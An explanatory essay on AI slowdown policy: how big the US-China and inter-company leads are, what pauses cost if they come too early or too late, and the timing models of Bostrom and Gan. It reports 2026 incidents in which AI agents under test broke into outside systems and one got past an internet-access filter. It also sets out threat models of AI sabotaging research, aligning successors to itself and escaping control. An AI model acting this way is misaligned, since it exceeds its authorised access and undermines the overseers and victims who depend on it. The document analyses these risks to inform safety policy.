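# When to spend an AI safety margin: the costs of slowing down too early and too late

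## What a safety margin is and how it is spent

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI systems that become more capable every few months. Many researchers, some of them at those companies, fear that a strong enough system could permanently escape human control. Safety research aims to prevent this, for instance by working out what happens inside a model or by training it to pursue only the goals its developers intend, but it takes time. A developer or country that is ahead of its rivals can gain some of that time by slowing down. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

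It is hard to know when to spend the margin. Suppose the leading company finds that a model has cheated on a test of its honesty, or that a training run has produced a much larger jump in ability than anyone planned for. This may be a fault that engineers can fix in a week, or the first sign of a problem that gets worse with each generation. The company can delay for a few months before a competitor overtakes it. If it uses those months now and the sign turns out to mean little, it won't have them next year, when its systems are stronger and a month of delay might do more good. But if it saves them for next year, it may act too late.

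### Lead and margin

The *lead* is how long ago the leading developer or country was where its closest rival is now. The *safety margin* is how many months the leader can delay before a rival overtakes it. Public debate often confuses the two. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI czar, has said that the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counts. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes this as a short statement of the case against slowing down.

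If the leader stops, a rival that trails by six months will need more than six months to catch up, because it got where it is partly by copying. It trains its models on the answers of the leader's models (distillation) and adopts algorithms that the leader discovered. Once the leader stops, it produces nothing new to copy. The closer the rival gets to the leader's level, the less it has left to borrow, so it has to cover the last stretch with its own, slower research. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted altogether.

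The one-year figure is based on judgement. The economist Li Gan has since built a model in which copying fades in this way (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026), but the lead and the catch-up time are inputs to the model, so it explains the estimate without confirming it. Somewhat better support comes from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which places Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if their developers could not follow American work closely. ChinaTalk is estimating the lead without copying, while the AI Futures Project estimates the time needed to catch a leader that has stopped, but in both estimates less copying roughly doubles the time.

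tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, want the debate to drop the present gap altogether and ask what the gap would become if the US slowed. They divide China's capabilities into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a US-derived part, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The larger the second part, the longer the margin should be relative to the lead. Not everything in it dries up when the leader stops, though. Smuggled chips go on arriving. And a thief who copies the leader's frozen model has caught up that same day, whatever the margin was on paper. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from secure against a determined state, so this is a serious hole in the one-year figure.

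### How long the leads are

Most estimates of the gap between the US and China lie around half a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines scores from many benchmarks into one capability index, found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and always by between four and fourteen months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the gap at only three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. If anything, the gap seems to have been growing recently. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, a trade-press summary of other outlets' reporting, said in November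 2026 that it might reach nine months as the US tightens its rules on renting out chips and American companies defend themselves better against distillation.

Models with open weights offer another yardstick, since anyone can download and run them. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one it is catching up with. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that the lag in cyber capability was six to seven months in October.

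The four-month figure is probably too low, partly because closed companies do not always release their best models. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It cautions that private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals and so exaggerate the gap.

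Leads between companies are much shorter. Epoch AI tracked which model ranked first on its index from March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days. The seventeen models that followed held it for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead among them, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch counts models rather than companies, so a company appears to lose the lead when it releases a better model (GPT-5 gave way to GPT-5 Pro after 61 days). It also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the statistical noise. Both choices make companies' leads look shorter than they are, but the correction would have to be very large to raise the median from seven weeks to half a year.

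A single company also cannot count on the bonus that a country gets. Its closest rivals have plenty of chips and do their own research, so less of their progress depends on copying it. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months rather than twelve. The margin is shorter than the lead because research is accelerating, so the follower covers the same ground faster than the leader did. One company acting alone may therefore have only weeks of margin to spend, while the companies of a leading country may have many months if a law or an agreement makes them slow down together.

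### Which ways of slowing use up margin

*Spending the margin* means slowing or stopping capability work so that safety work can catch up, which uses up some or all of the months in the margin. A *slowdown* is any reduction in the pace of capability work, and a *pause* is a complete stop. How much of the margin a measure uses depends on where it takes its computing power ("compute") from. A frontier company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and only a cut in capability research delays the next model.

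A full pause uses up margin at the highest rate, about a month for every month it lasts. In the simplest version that the AI Futures Project proposes, the government requires companies to use all their compute to serve customers. This rule is easy to check and keeps revenue coming in. Some progress could still continue, since a company could generate training data in advance and its staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. The rule also leaves no compute for safety research, and the AI Futures Project treats it as a stopgap. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares it with a pause that moves compute from capability research to safety. In his scenario a company normally gives half its compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety, so such a pause raises the safety share elevenfold, to 55 percent.

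Slower capability work costs less per month. The AI Futures Project offers several forms of it:

- minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results the company publishes, which leaves 5 percent for capability research;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to automate their AI research;
- a cap on the risk each company may run per month, which outside assessors would estimate.

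Such measures use up less of the margin than the cut in compute suggests because, as ChinaTalk points out, each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of research compute. If so, a company that cut research from half its compute to 5 percent would still move at about a third of its former speed, and a month of this would use up two thirds of a month of margin. The square root is a modelling choice, so the exact fraction is unreliable.

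Moving compute to safety research uses up margin only if the compute comes out of capability research. If the company takes it from customers instead, capability work continues as before, but the company loses revenue and provides worse service. A leader that sees ambiguous signs can therefore move compute from customers right away, before deciding whether to spend any margin. The line between safety and capability research is blurry, however, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. It wants companies to publish the research they count as safety, so that they have no reason to hide capability work in it. Foreign rivals could then also use any useful tricks that were published.

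Holding back a release is different again, because the company keeps building. ChinaTalk gives the example of US companies holding back each new model for an extra six months. If following closely is worth about six months to Chinese developers, they lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap hardly changes and might even widen. The delay gives the company time to test a model before the public uses it, but it doesn't address dangers that arise earlier, while the model is still inside the company and perhaps already being used to help build its successor.

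The AI Futures Project argues that a leader which slows capability work and sprints on security could end up further ahead by the time systems become superhuman. If it instead races ahead with poor security, a rival can steal its strongest models soon after it trains them. The project also notes that the US could speed up again if China came close, so beginning a slowdown does not commit a country to spending the whole margin.

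### Four outcomes

There are four possible cases, depending on whether the leader slows down and whether its current systems are dangerous. "Dangerous" here means that these systems, or the ones the leader is about to train, could cause a catastrophe unless safety work catches up first.

| | Danger is present | Danger is not present |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader slows down** | Safety work gets time while it can still help. Less margin remains. | *False alarm*: the leader has used up margin, and the systems of the moment did not call for it. |
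| **The leader does not slow down** | Catastrophe may follow, or the leader passes the *point of no return*, after which slowing down can no longer prevent it. | The leader loses nothing and keeps its margin for later. |

The columns refer to the AI systems that exist at the time of the decision. Someone who expects AI to become extremely dangerous in three years can still regard a slowdown today as a false alarm, and may find it an especially painful one. The outcome in each box is also uncertain. Safety work can fail despite the extra months, and a leader that ignores a real danger may be lucky. The leader may not learn afterwards which box it was in. If it slows down and nothing happens, the alarm may have been false or the slowdown may have worked.

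### The hazard rate

Luck of this kind needs a unit. The *hazard rate* is the monthly risk of catastrophe for a world that has escaped it so far. Adding up the rates of successive months gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability that the catastrophe has struck by the end is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

At 1 percent a month for a year, $H = 12 \times 0.01 = 0.12$ and $P$ is about 11 percent. $P$ is slightly below 12 percent because the later months count only if the earlier ones passed safely. This difference hardly matters for small risks, but it does for large ones. In an example from the AI Futures Project, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent if companies go at full speed through the year and a half between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly everything. That corresponds to $H \approx 1.39$, or nearly 8 percent a month on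 average. Halving the hazard in every month would reduce the probability by only a third, to 50 percent. The same example allows each company a risk of about 1 percent a month. If three companies are at that limit and their risks are added to give 3 percent a month, the total over a year is about 30 percent. The group offers these figures for illustration and says it is highly uncertain about what underlies them.

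Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, divides the hazard into *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard builds up with every month of use, while step hazard builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Slowing down therefore increases state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, because the same steps are spread over more months. A pause adds no step hazard while it lasts, but the existing model keeps running and can still do harm.

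Extra time lowers the total risk only if the safety research done in that time reduces it by more than the additional exposure adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current model carries a risk of 0.2 percent a month and that training the next one carries a one-time risk of 5 percent. Waiting six months adds 1.2 percentage points of risk from the current model, so the wait lowers the total only if six months of research bring the training risk below 3.8 percent, a cut of about a quarter (somewhat less if the research also makes the current model safer). If the current model is the main danger, a pause in training does not remove it, because that model is still running. The AI Futures Project considers the case of a company that catches its model trying to align the next model to itself. Slowing down would probably help in that case, but the company should first take the model out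 of use.

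## What slowing down too early costs

A leader that slows down on a false alarm has fewer months of its lead left for a later danger. Its customers get less, everyone waits longer for whatever good more advanced AI would do, and the next call to slow down may meet more resistance. These losses differ a lot in size, and the size of the largest depends mostly on whose lives one counts.

### Months that are gone when the danger comes

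Suppose a leader with a twelve-month margin spends four months of it on a false alarm. If a real danger appears a year later, the leader has at most eight months left to spend on it. If the first four months produced nothing, the leader has wasted a third of the original margin.

But safety research on today's models can also protect later ones. Gan assumes that safety knowledge accumulates. In his scenario, a month of safety research at the usual share of compute removes 8.3 percent of the hazard of every later model, whenever that month falls. If all of this knowledge carries over, the leader has done four months of work in advance. If half of it no longer applies once systems are much stronger, four early months are worth two late ones.

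The scenario even supports slowing down before anything is dangerous. It begins when AI has fully automated coding and the model in use carries a hazard of only about 0.2 percent a month. A year's pause then would strictly be a false alarm, but if the company moves its research compute to safety during that year, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75 percent to 15 percent, or to about 31 percent if half the knowledge is lost along the way.

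Gan fitted the 8.3 percent figure to the AI Futures Project's guess about how much a system of outside safety assessments would reduce the risk. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. It is just as uncertain how much of the research on one model carries over to the next. A method for looking inside one model might work on its successor with little change, but a fix that stops one model from cheating on tests might be useless on a model trained differently.

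The months of an early pause also have to go into research. In Gan's model, a pause that moves compute from capability research to safety builds knowledge at 2.16 times the usual speed. If all compute serves customers instead, knowledge builds at half the usual speed, because the company still learns something from the models it has in use. This second kind of pause uses up the same margin and yields less than a quarter of the knowledge, so a government worried about false alarms has a reason to avoid it, even though it is easier to check.

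### Customers and revenue

Gan also calculates what customers would lose. He assumes that the monthly value of AI services grows with the square root of the compute that serves customers, multiplied by the model's quality, and that quality rises tenfold during the scenario. The company must keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and reach each milestone no more than a year late. Gan considers plans in which the company first gives all its compute to safety research and then develops its models at the usual pace.

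The cheapest such plan begins with 7.5 months of safety work, during which customers receive no services. After that, the company gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over five years, but 52 percent over the first two.

The two figures differ so much because most of the five-year value comes late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario and the models keep improving, so at full speed five years of service are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two. A loss of 4.1 percent of the five-year value therefore equals about 56 percent of the two-year value, and more than nine tenths of the loss falls within the first two years. Customers who can wait lose little, but the loss is a much bigger problem for a company that has to pay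 for its data centres in the meantime.

The company could also lose more than its customers do. Gan's model has no rivals, so the company keeps all its customers even after giving them nothing for 7.5 months. Real customers would sign up with a competitor within days, and many would stay there. But if the company takes the compute from capability research instead, customers keep the models they have and only wait longer for better ones.

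Gan does not weight the services by the chance that people survive to use them. In his scenario, the 7.5-month plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, so this weighting would make the plan look far better than full speed. It would not justify slowing down for a false alarm, because the risk was low to begin with and the early work protects nothing later.

### Benefits that come later

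About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure both. If it did so immediately, each month of delay would mean about five million more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a risky operation.

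His first model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average (a global life expectancy of 73 years minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded). With it, Bostrom assumes, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

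$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97.1\%.$$

So for people who want only to maximise their own life expectancy, a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing them is better than no launch. This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33.3 percent.

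"Never" is a weak alternative, however, and the second model allows waiting. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate $m_0 = 1/40$, or 2.5 percent a year. After a successful launch the rate is $m_1 = 1/1400$. Safety research reduces the probability that the launch fails from $p_0$ today to $p_0e^{-rt}$ after $t$ years. Another year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die during that year and miss the long life. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

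$$P^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r},$$

and the best waiting time is $t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln(p_0/P^*)$, or zero if the risk is already below $P^*$. This is a rearrangement of Bostrom's formula, and it makes plain that the acceptable risk does not depend on the starting risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, $r$ is about 0.105 and $P^*$ is about 19 percent. At that point, another year would lower the risk of failure by about two percentage points. In the same year 2.5 percent of people would die, each of whom would have had an 81 percent chance of the long life, so the gain and the loss are about equal.

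*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following delays, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(For a starting risk of 95 percent and a yearly fall of 1 percent, the paper also prints 14.3 years. This looks like a slip, since the formula gives about 31.)

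Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, while rates in between favour a long delay. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, a year of waiting lowers it by only half a percentage point, which doesn't make up for the people who die in that year. If it falls by 90 percent a year, it is down to 5 percent after one year and 0.5 percent after two, and further waiting can lower it very little.

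The best delay also depends on people's preferences. If they value each future year 3 percent less than the year before it, the best delay for a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year rises from zero to 29 years, because the distant centuries of life now count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, launching at once is best again. With fast safety progress, neither assumption changes the best delay much.

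The model's constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year overstates the harm of short delays. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people alive today are not old, so most of their deaths will come in later decades, whereas the model spreads them evenly. At the actual rate of about 0.8 percent, and with risk falling by 10 percent a year, the acceptable risk is about 6 percent instead of 19. Someone who starts from a 20 percent risk should then wait several years instead of eight months. This difference matters a good deal to a leader whose whole margin is only months long.

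A false alarm also leads to these deaths only if it delays a successful launch. If one company pauses for a month, its rivals carry on, and the benefits arrive no later than the nearest rival would deliver them. A coordinated slowdown delays every company, but safety work done during it might shorten the wait just before launch, so slowing down for a month today need not delay the launch by a month.

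### Whose lives count

Bostrom gave almost the opposite advice in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), where he counted everyone who could ever live if humanity spread through space. Each year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives, but only a tiny fraction of the total, because the resources would last for billions of years. Extinction would lose all of those lives, so he estimated that cutting the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

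The two works are compatible, because the 2026 paper counts only people alive now and Bostrom leaves the wider count to future work. The same formula gives an idea of how much this choice matters. If all future generations count, individual deaths during the wait hardly affect the total, and the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year (an invented figure), it replaces the 2.5 percent death rate in the formula. Under the same assumptions about AI, with its risk falling by 10 percent a year, the acceptable risk drops from 19 percent to just under 1 percent, and the best delay from a 50 percent starting risk grows from nine years to about 38.

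Binder (2021) examined this kind of trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found it worrying that selfish actors who value their own survival should rationally accept even more risk. A company or government leader who thinks mainly about their own lifespan would therefore consider a false alarm much worse than someone who thinks about future generations would.

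In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability by publishing the perspective that favours haste and postponing the other, so that he can say he recommends neither. Bostrom does write that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and the paper's title limits its scope to existing people, so Häggström's complaint is more about emphasis than about an error in the argument.

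Häggström's other objections are stronger. Many people alive today want humanity to go on after they die. Bostrom counts people's concern for others only if those others are alive, and he argues that concern for grandchildren and concern for grandparents roughly cancel out. Häggström expects that most people would refuse to take even a 1 percent risk of being killed in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He offers no survey, but if he is right, the model does not describe what the people it counts want. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and a calculation of life expectancy cannot show that they consent.

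Critics can also object to a footnote in Bostrom's paper, which lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years would count as a small improvement, because it gives an average of 42 years per person (3 percent of 1,400) instead of 40. Hardly anyone would accept this, so expected years of life are clearly not all that matters, even if we count only people alive today.

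*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the idea that AI needs a different framework from housing, medicine or war, and traces that idea back to "Astronomical Waste". Someone who agrees with the essay will judge a delay by how it affects people in the coming decades, and will see false alarms as seriously harmful.

The gap between ten million years and a few months comes mainly from whether future generations count. For those who count only the living, the answer depends mostly on how much they value a very long life and whether they could get one another way. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years if effective anti-ageing treatments were in sight without superintelligence.

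### Slowing down a second time

If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Bostrom lists this first among many ways that pausing can backfire. Many of the others, such as regulation that produces only paperwork or a temporary ban that becomes permanent, apply mainly to pauses that governments impose. A company that uses its own lead to pause avoids most of them, and its pause ends once a competitor catches up. An early pause could still make people trust later pauses less, but no one knows how much. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September, but both pauses followed real incidents, so they provide little evidence of how a company behaves after a false alarm.

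### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the two-week pause covered training aimed at deployment, and the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI still began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to customers on 3 September.

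The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference with its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, but gave no date. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

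Anthropic also slowed down. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings where models practise, for several weeks.

The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a two-week pause that stopped all progress would lose about 0.6 points. This is a rough upper estimate for OpenAI's August pause, because OpenAI paused only one kind of training and its other research could continue. A company may also recover some of the delay, since it can progress faster after a pause with the computing power it has built up in the meantime. However, the estimate leaves out the large run that OpenAI held until 28 August. If the next model depended on that run, the delay could have been longer than two weeks. Between competing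 companies, even two weeks is not negligible, because a model typically holds first place on the index for about seven weeks.

OpenAI lost ground to a rival that month on at least one ranking. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 equally, at 53 points. By 29 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The September pause cannot explain this, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that set off the pause. The August pause may have contributed a little, but Anthropic had also paused some of its training that summer and still took the lead.

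## What slowing down too late costs

A leader that slows down too late may still have its whole margin, unlike one that slows down too early, but the extra months may no longer do any good.

### When it is too late

The obvious deadline for slowing down is the catastrophe. By then the loss is total or close to it, and the event gives no usable warning, so the AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate risk in advance. If a single failure is irreversible, an evaluation done afterwards comes too late to be useful.

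The chance to act may end well before that. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. He thinks this could come years before the classic milestones of advanced AI. In one of his examples, a developer has superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Others will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Nothing terrible has happened yet, but the developer could pause for its entire margin and change very little.

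A leader could also slow down too late while its research seems to be going well. The AI Futures Project worries about the moment AI systems can sabotage research and align the next model to themselves. AI would do much of the safety research during a slowdown, and if that work can't be trusted, the extra months would help little. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns that matters could get worse if a company gives a model with harmful tendencies full control over developing stronger ones.

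Companies can partly anticipate this by measuring how much of their research AI does. The Institute for Progress wants them to publish such figures. It notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has AI doing over 99 percent of the tasks by 2032. But measuring AI's share of the work doesn't show whether the work is sound, and a model that sabotaged research would presumably hide it. This loss need not be permanent. A company that has kept an older model it trusts can go back to it and redo the work, though it would lose the months in between.

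Theft is harder to undo, because once someone has copied a dangerous model, the leader can't get the copy back or control how it is used. The leader may not notice the theft, although it can find out beforehand how weak its security is. The Institute for Progress proposes security guidelines for model weights (the files that hold what a model has learned) and a government facility to test them. A thief without the computing power to build a better model may still be able to run the stolen one, so restraint could still delay the next generation. Imitation has a similar effect, but more slowly. Open models follow closely enough that a dangerous ability the leader keeps to itself today may be available to anyone by next year.

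Lastly, people may come to depend on AI so heavily that they could switch it off only in theory. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, fairly weak systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, while capabilities improve much faster than safety. This is probably the easiest case to notice in advance, since anyone can follow sales and usage, but it doesn't happen on a clear date.

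A "soft" point of no return, after which people could still turn AI off but lack the geopolitical will, may also be reversible. In the discussion of *AI timelines and points of no return* on LessWrong, one reader reasonably objects that will comes and goes, so losing it need not be permanent. The Institute for Progress expects the public to demand action if serious harm appears, and fears that governments would respond with something crude, such as a ban on new data centres. But a country that changes its mind after becoming dependent on AI has to give up much more than one that never depended on it.

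Whether it is too late to act depends on the measure. After a model is stolen, a pause by the leader does little about the stolen copy, but an agreement that limits the thief's access to chips might still work.

### Reaction time

To slow down in time, the leader has to notice the danger, decide to act and make the decision take effect. AI keeps improving while it does so. A common measure of ability is the length of task an AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every $D$ months and the reaction takes $T$ months, it grows by a factor of

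$$2^{T/D}$$

before the slowdown begins.

| Reaction time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 64 |

The Institute for Progress cites a doubling time of roughly seven months for software tasks. Anthropic put the more recent figure at about four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Monthly doubling is a hypothetical rate that might follow if AI took over AI research and sped it up a lot. The Institute for Progress describes a more extreme possibility, with weekly or daily jumps as large as the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

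Suppose AI can do two-day tasks when the first sign of danger appears, and the reaction takes three months. With a four-month doubling time, AI can do tasks of about three and a half days when the slowdown starts. With monthly doubling it can do sixteen-day tasks. A leader that wants to stop before the sixteen-day mark therefore has to start reacting at nine or ten days in the first case and at two days in the second. (An alarm that goes off so early will also produce more false alarms.)

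Danger need not rise with task length, so the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per month, is a more direct measure of the harm from slowing down late. At 1 percent a month, taking three months to react adds about 3 percent to the probability of catastrophe. At nearly 8 percent a month, the average in the AI Futures Project's example of development at full speed, it adds about 21 percent. The group expects the risk to be lower early in such a period than later, so the same delay near the end would add more than 21 percent.

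AI might also shorten the time it takes to react, in which case faster progress would do less harm than the table implies. Software can monitor a training run continuously and stop it within seconds. But company boards and parliaments won't speed up nearly as much, so the faster AI improves, the more it matters who has the authority to order a stop without their approval.

### How long noticing took in 2026

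In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into several outside organisations' systems. The published dates give a rough measure of how long a developer takes to notice a break-in. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates for the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives them for three other organisations. The account of the break-in at the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, relies mostly on documents tabled in parliament by the Australian government and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

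| Intrusion | Began | Developer discovered it | Developer told the victims | Public disclosure | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | up to 55 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks |

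(Hugging Face had itself announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The Medicare intrusion fell on 19 June in Australian time.)

Counting the delay in the Hugging Face case as nine days understates it, because OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team at the company had noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff who investigated advised that the test run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered a serious compromise of an internal server, took it offline and put fixes in place. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. After the next alert, on 19 July, it began to stop the tests within six hours. It halted all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, and shut down a last version from the same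 family on 29 July.

54 days passed between the first observation and the decision to stop the tests. For most of that time, somebody at OpenAI had seen a sign of trouble, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests had judged it serious enough to do so. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It now plans to decide in advance which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause the work.

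The Medicare case was slow at almost every stage. OpenAI took 29 days after documenting the intrusion to send an email about it, to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, saw the email about a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email was sent. Ninety-eight days had passed by the time Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

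Even then, OpenAI's account was still changing. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that the company had learnt to inform people early, even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

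Anthropic began its review, which covered 141,006 test runs, on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had found all three incidents by the next day. But it began the review because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review that also followed that attack. Both of the long delays in the table therefore ended because of the Hugging Face attack, and might otherwise have gone on much longer.

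If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows about 1.4-fold in 55 days and 1.6- to 1.9-fold in the 12 to 16 weeks that Anthropic's earliest case took to be discovered. If it doubled every month, it would grow about 3.5-fold and 7- to 13-fold over the same periods. These figures cover only the time until discovery.

Other dangers may well take longer to discover than these incidents did. A break-in leaves logs and the victim may notice it, but sabotaged research might leave no clear trace and no victim to complain. The table also includes only incidents that have been found, and in October OpenAI was still reviewing its tests back to November 2025. On the other hand, neither company had searched its old test runs this thoroughly before July. Both have since promised closer monitoring, which should make discovery faster, but there are no comparable figures yet to show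 by how much.

### If danger grows gradually

The same events also support a more relaxed view. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the attack on its systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. Stopping it took about two days after detection, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. In one of Anthropic's cases, an outside service's automatic checks removed a harmful file after about an hour. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed. Anthropic expresses "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and more alignment work can overcome this type of risk. Detecting one attack also led two companies to find older intrusions and improve their safeguards, as one would hope if small failures come before large ones.

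However, most of the victims noticed nothing. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, and neither had the Australian government. Nobody stopped the Medicare intrusion while it was happening. It did limited damage, but that is little evidence of how well anyone would contain a more harmful one.

A better argument for the relaxed view is that AI progress may not speed up much. The Institute for Progress takes seriously the possibility that automated AI research would only sustain the present trend. Data could run short, or progress in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. It also notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues for narrow restrictions against specific,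 measurable risks, partly on the grounds that broader ones could concentrate power. This approach makes most sense if danger grows slowly enough for people to measure it before it becomes irreversible. It also makes reacting quickly more important, because the restrictions would come only after the first measurements.

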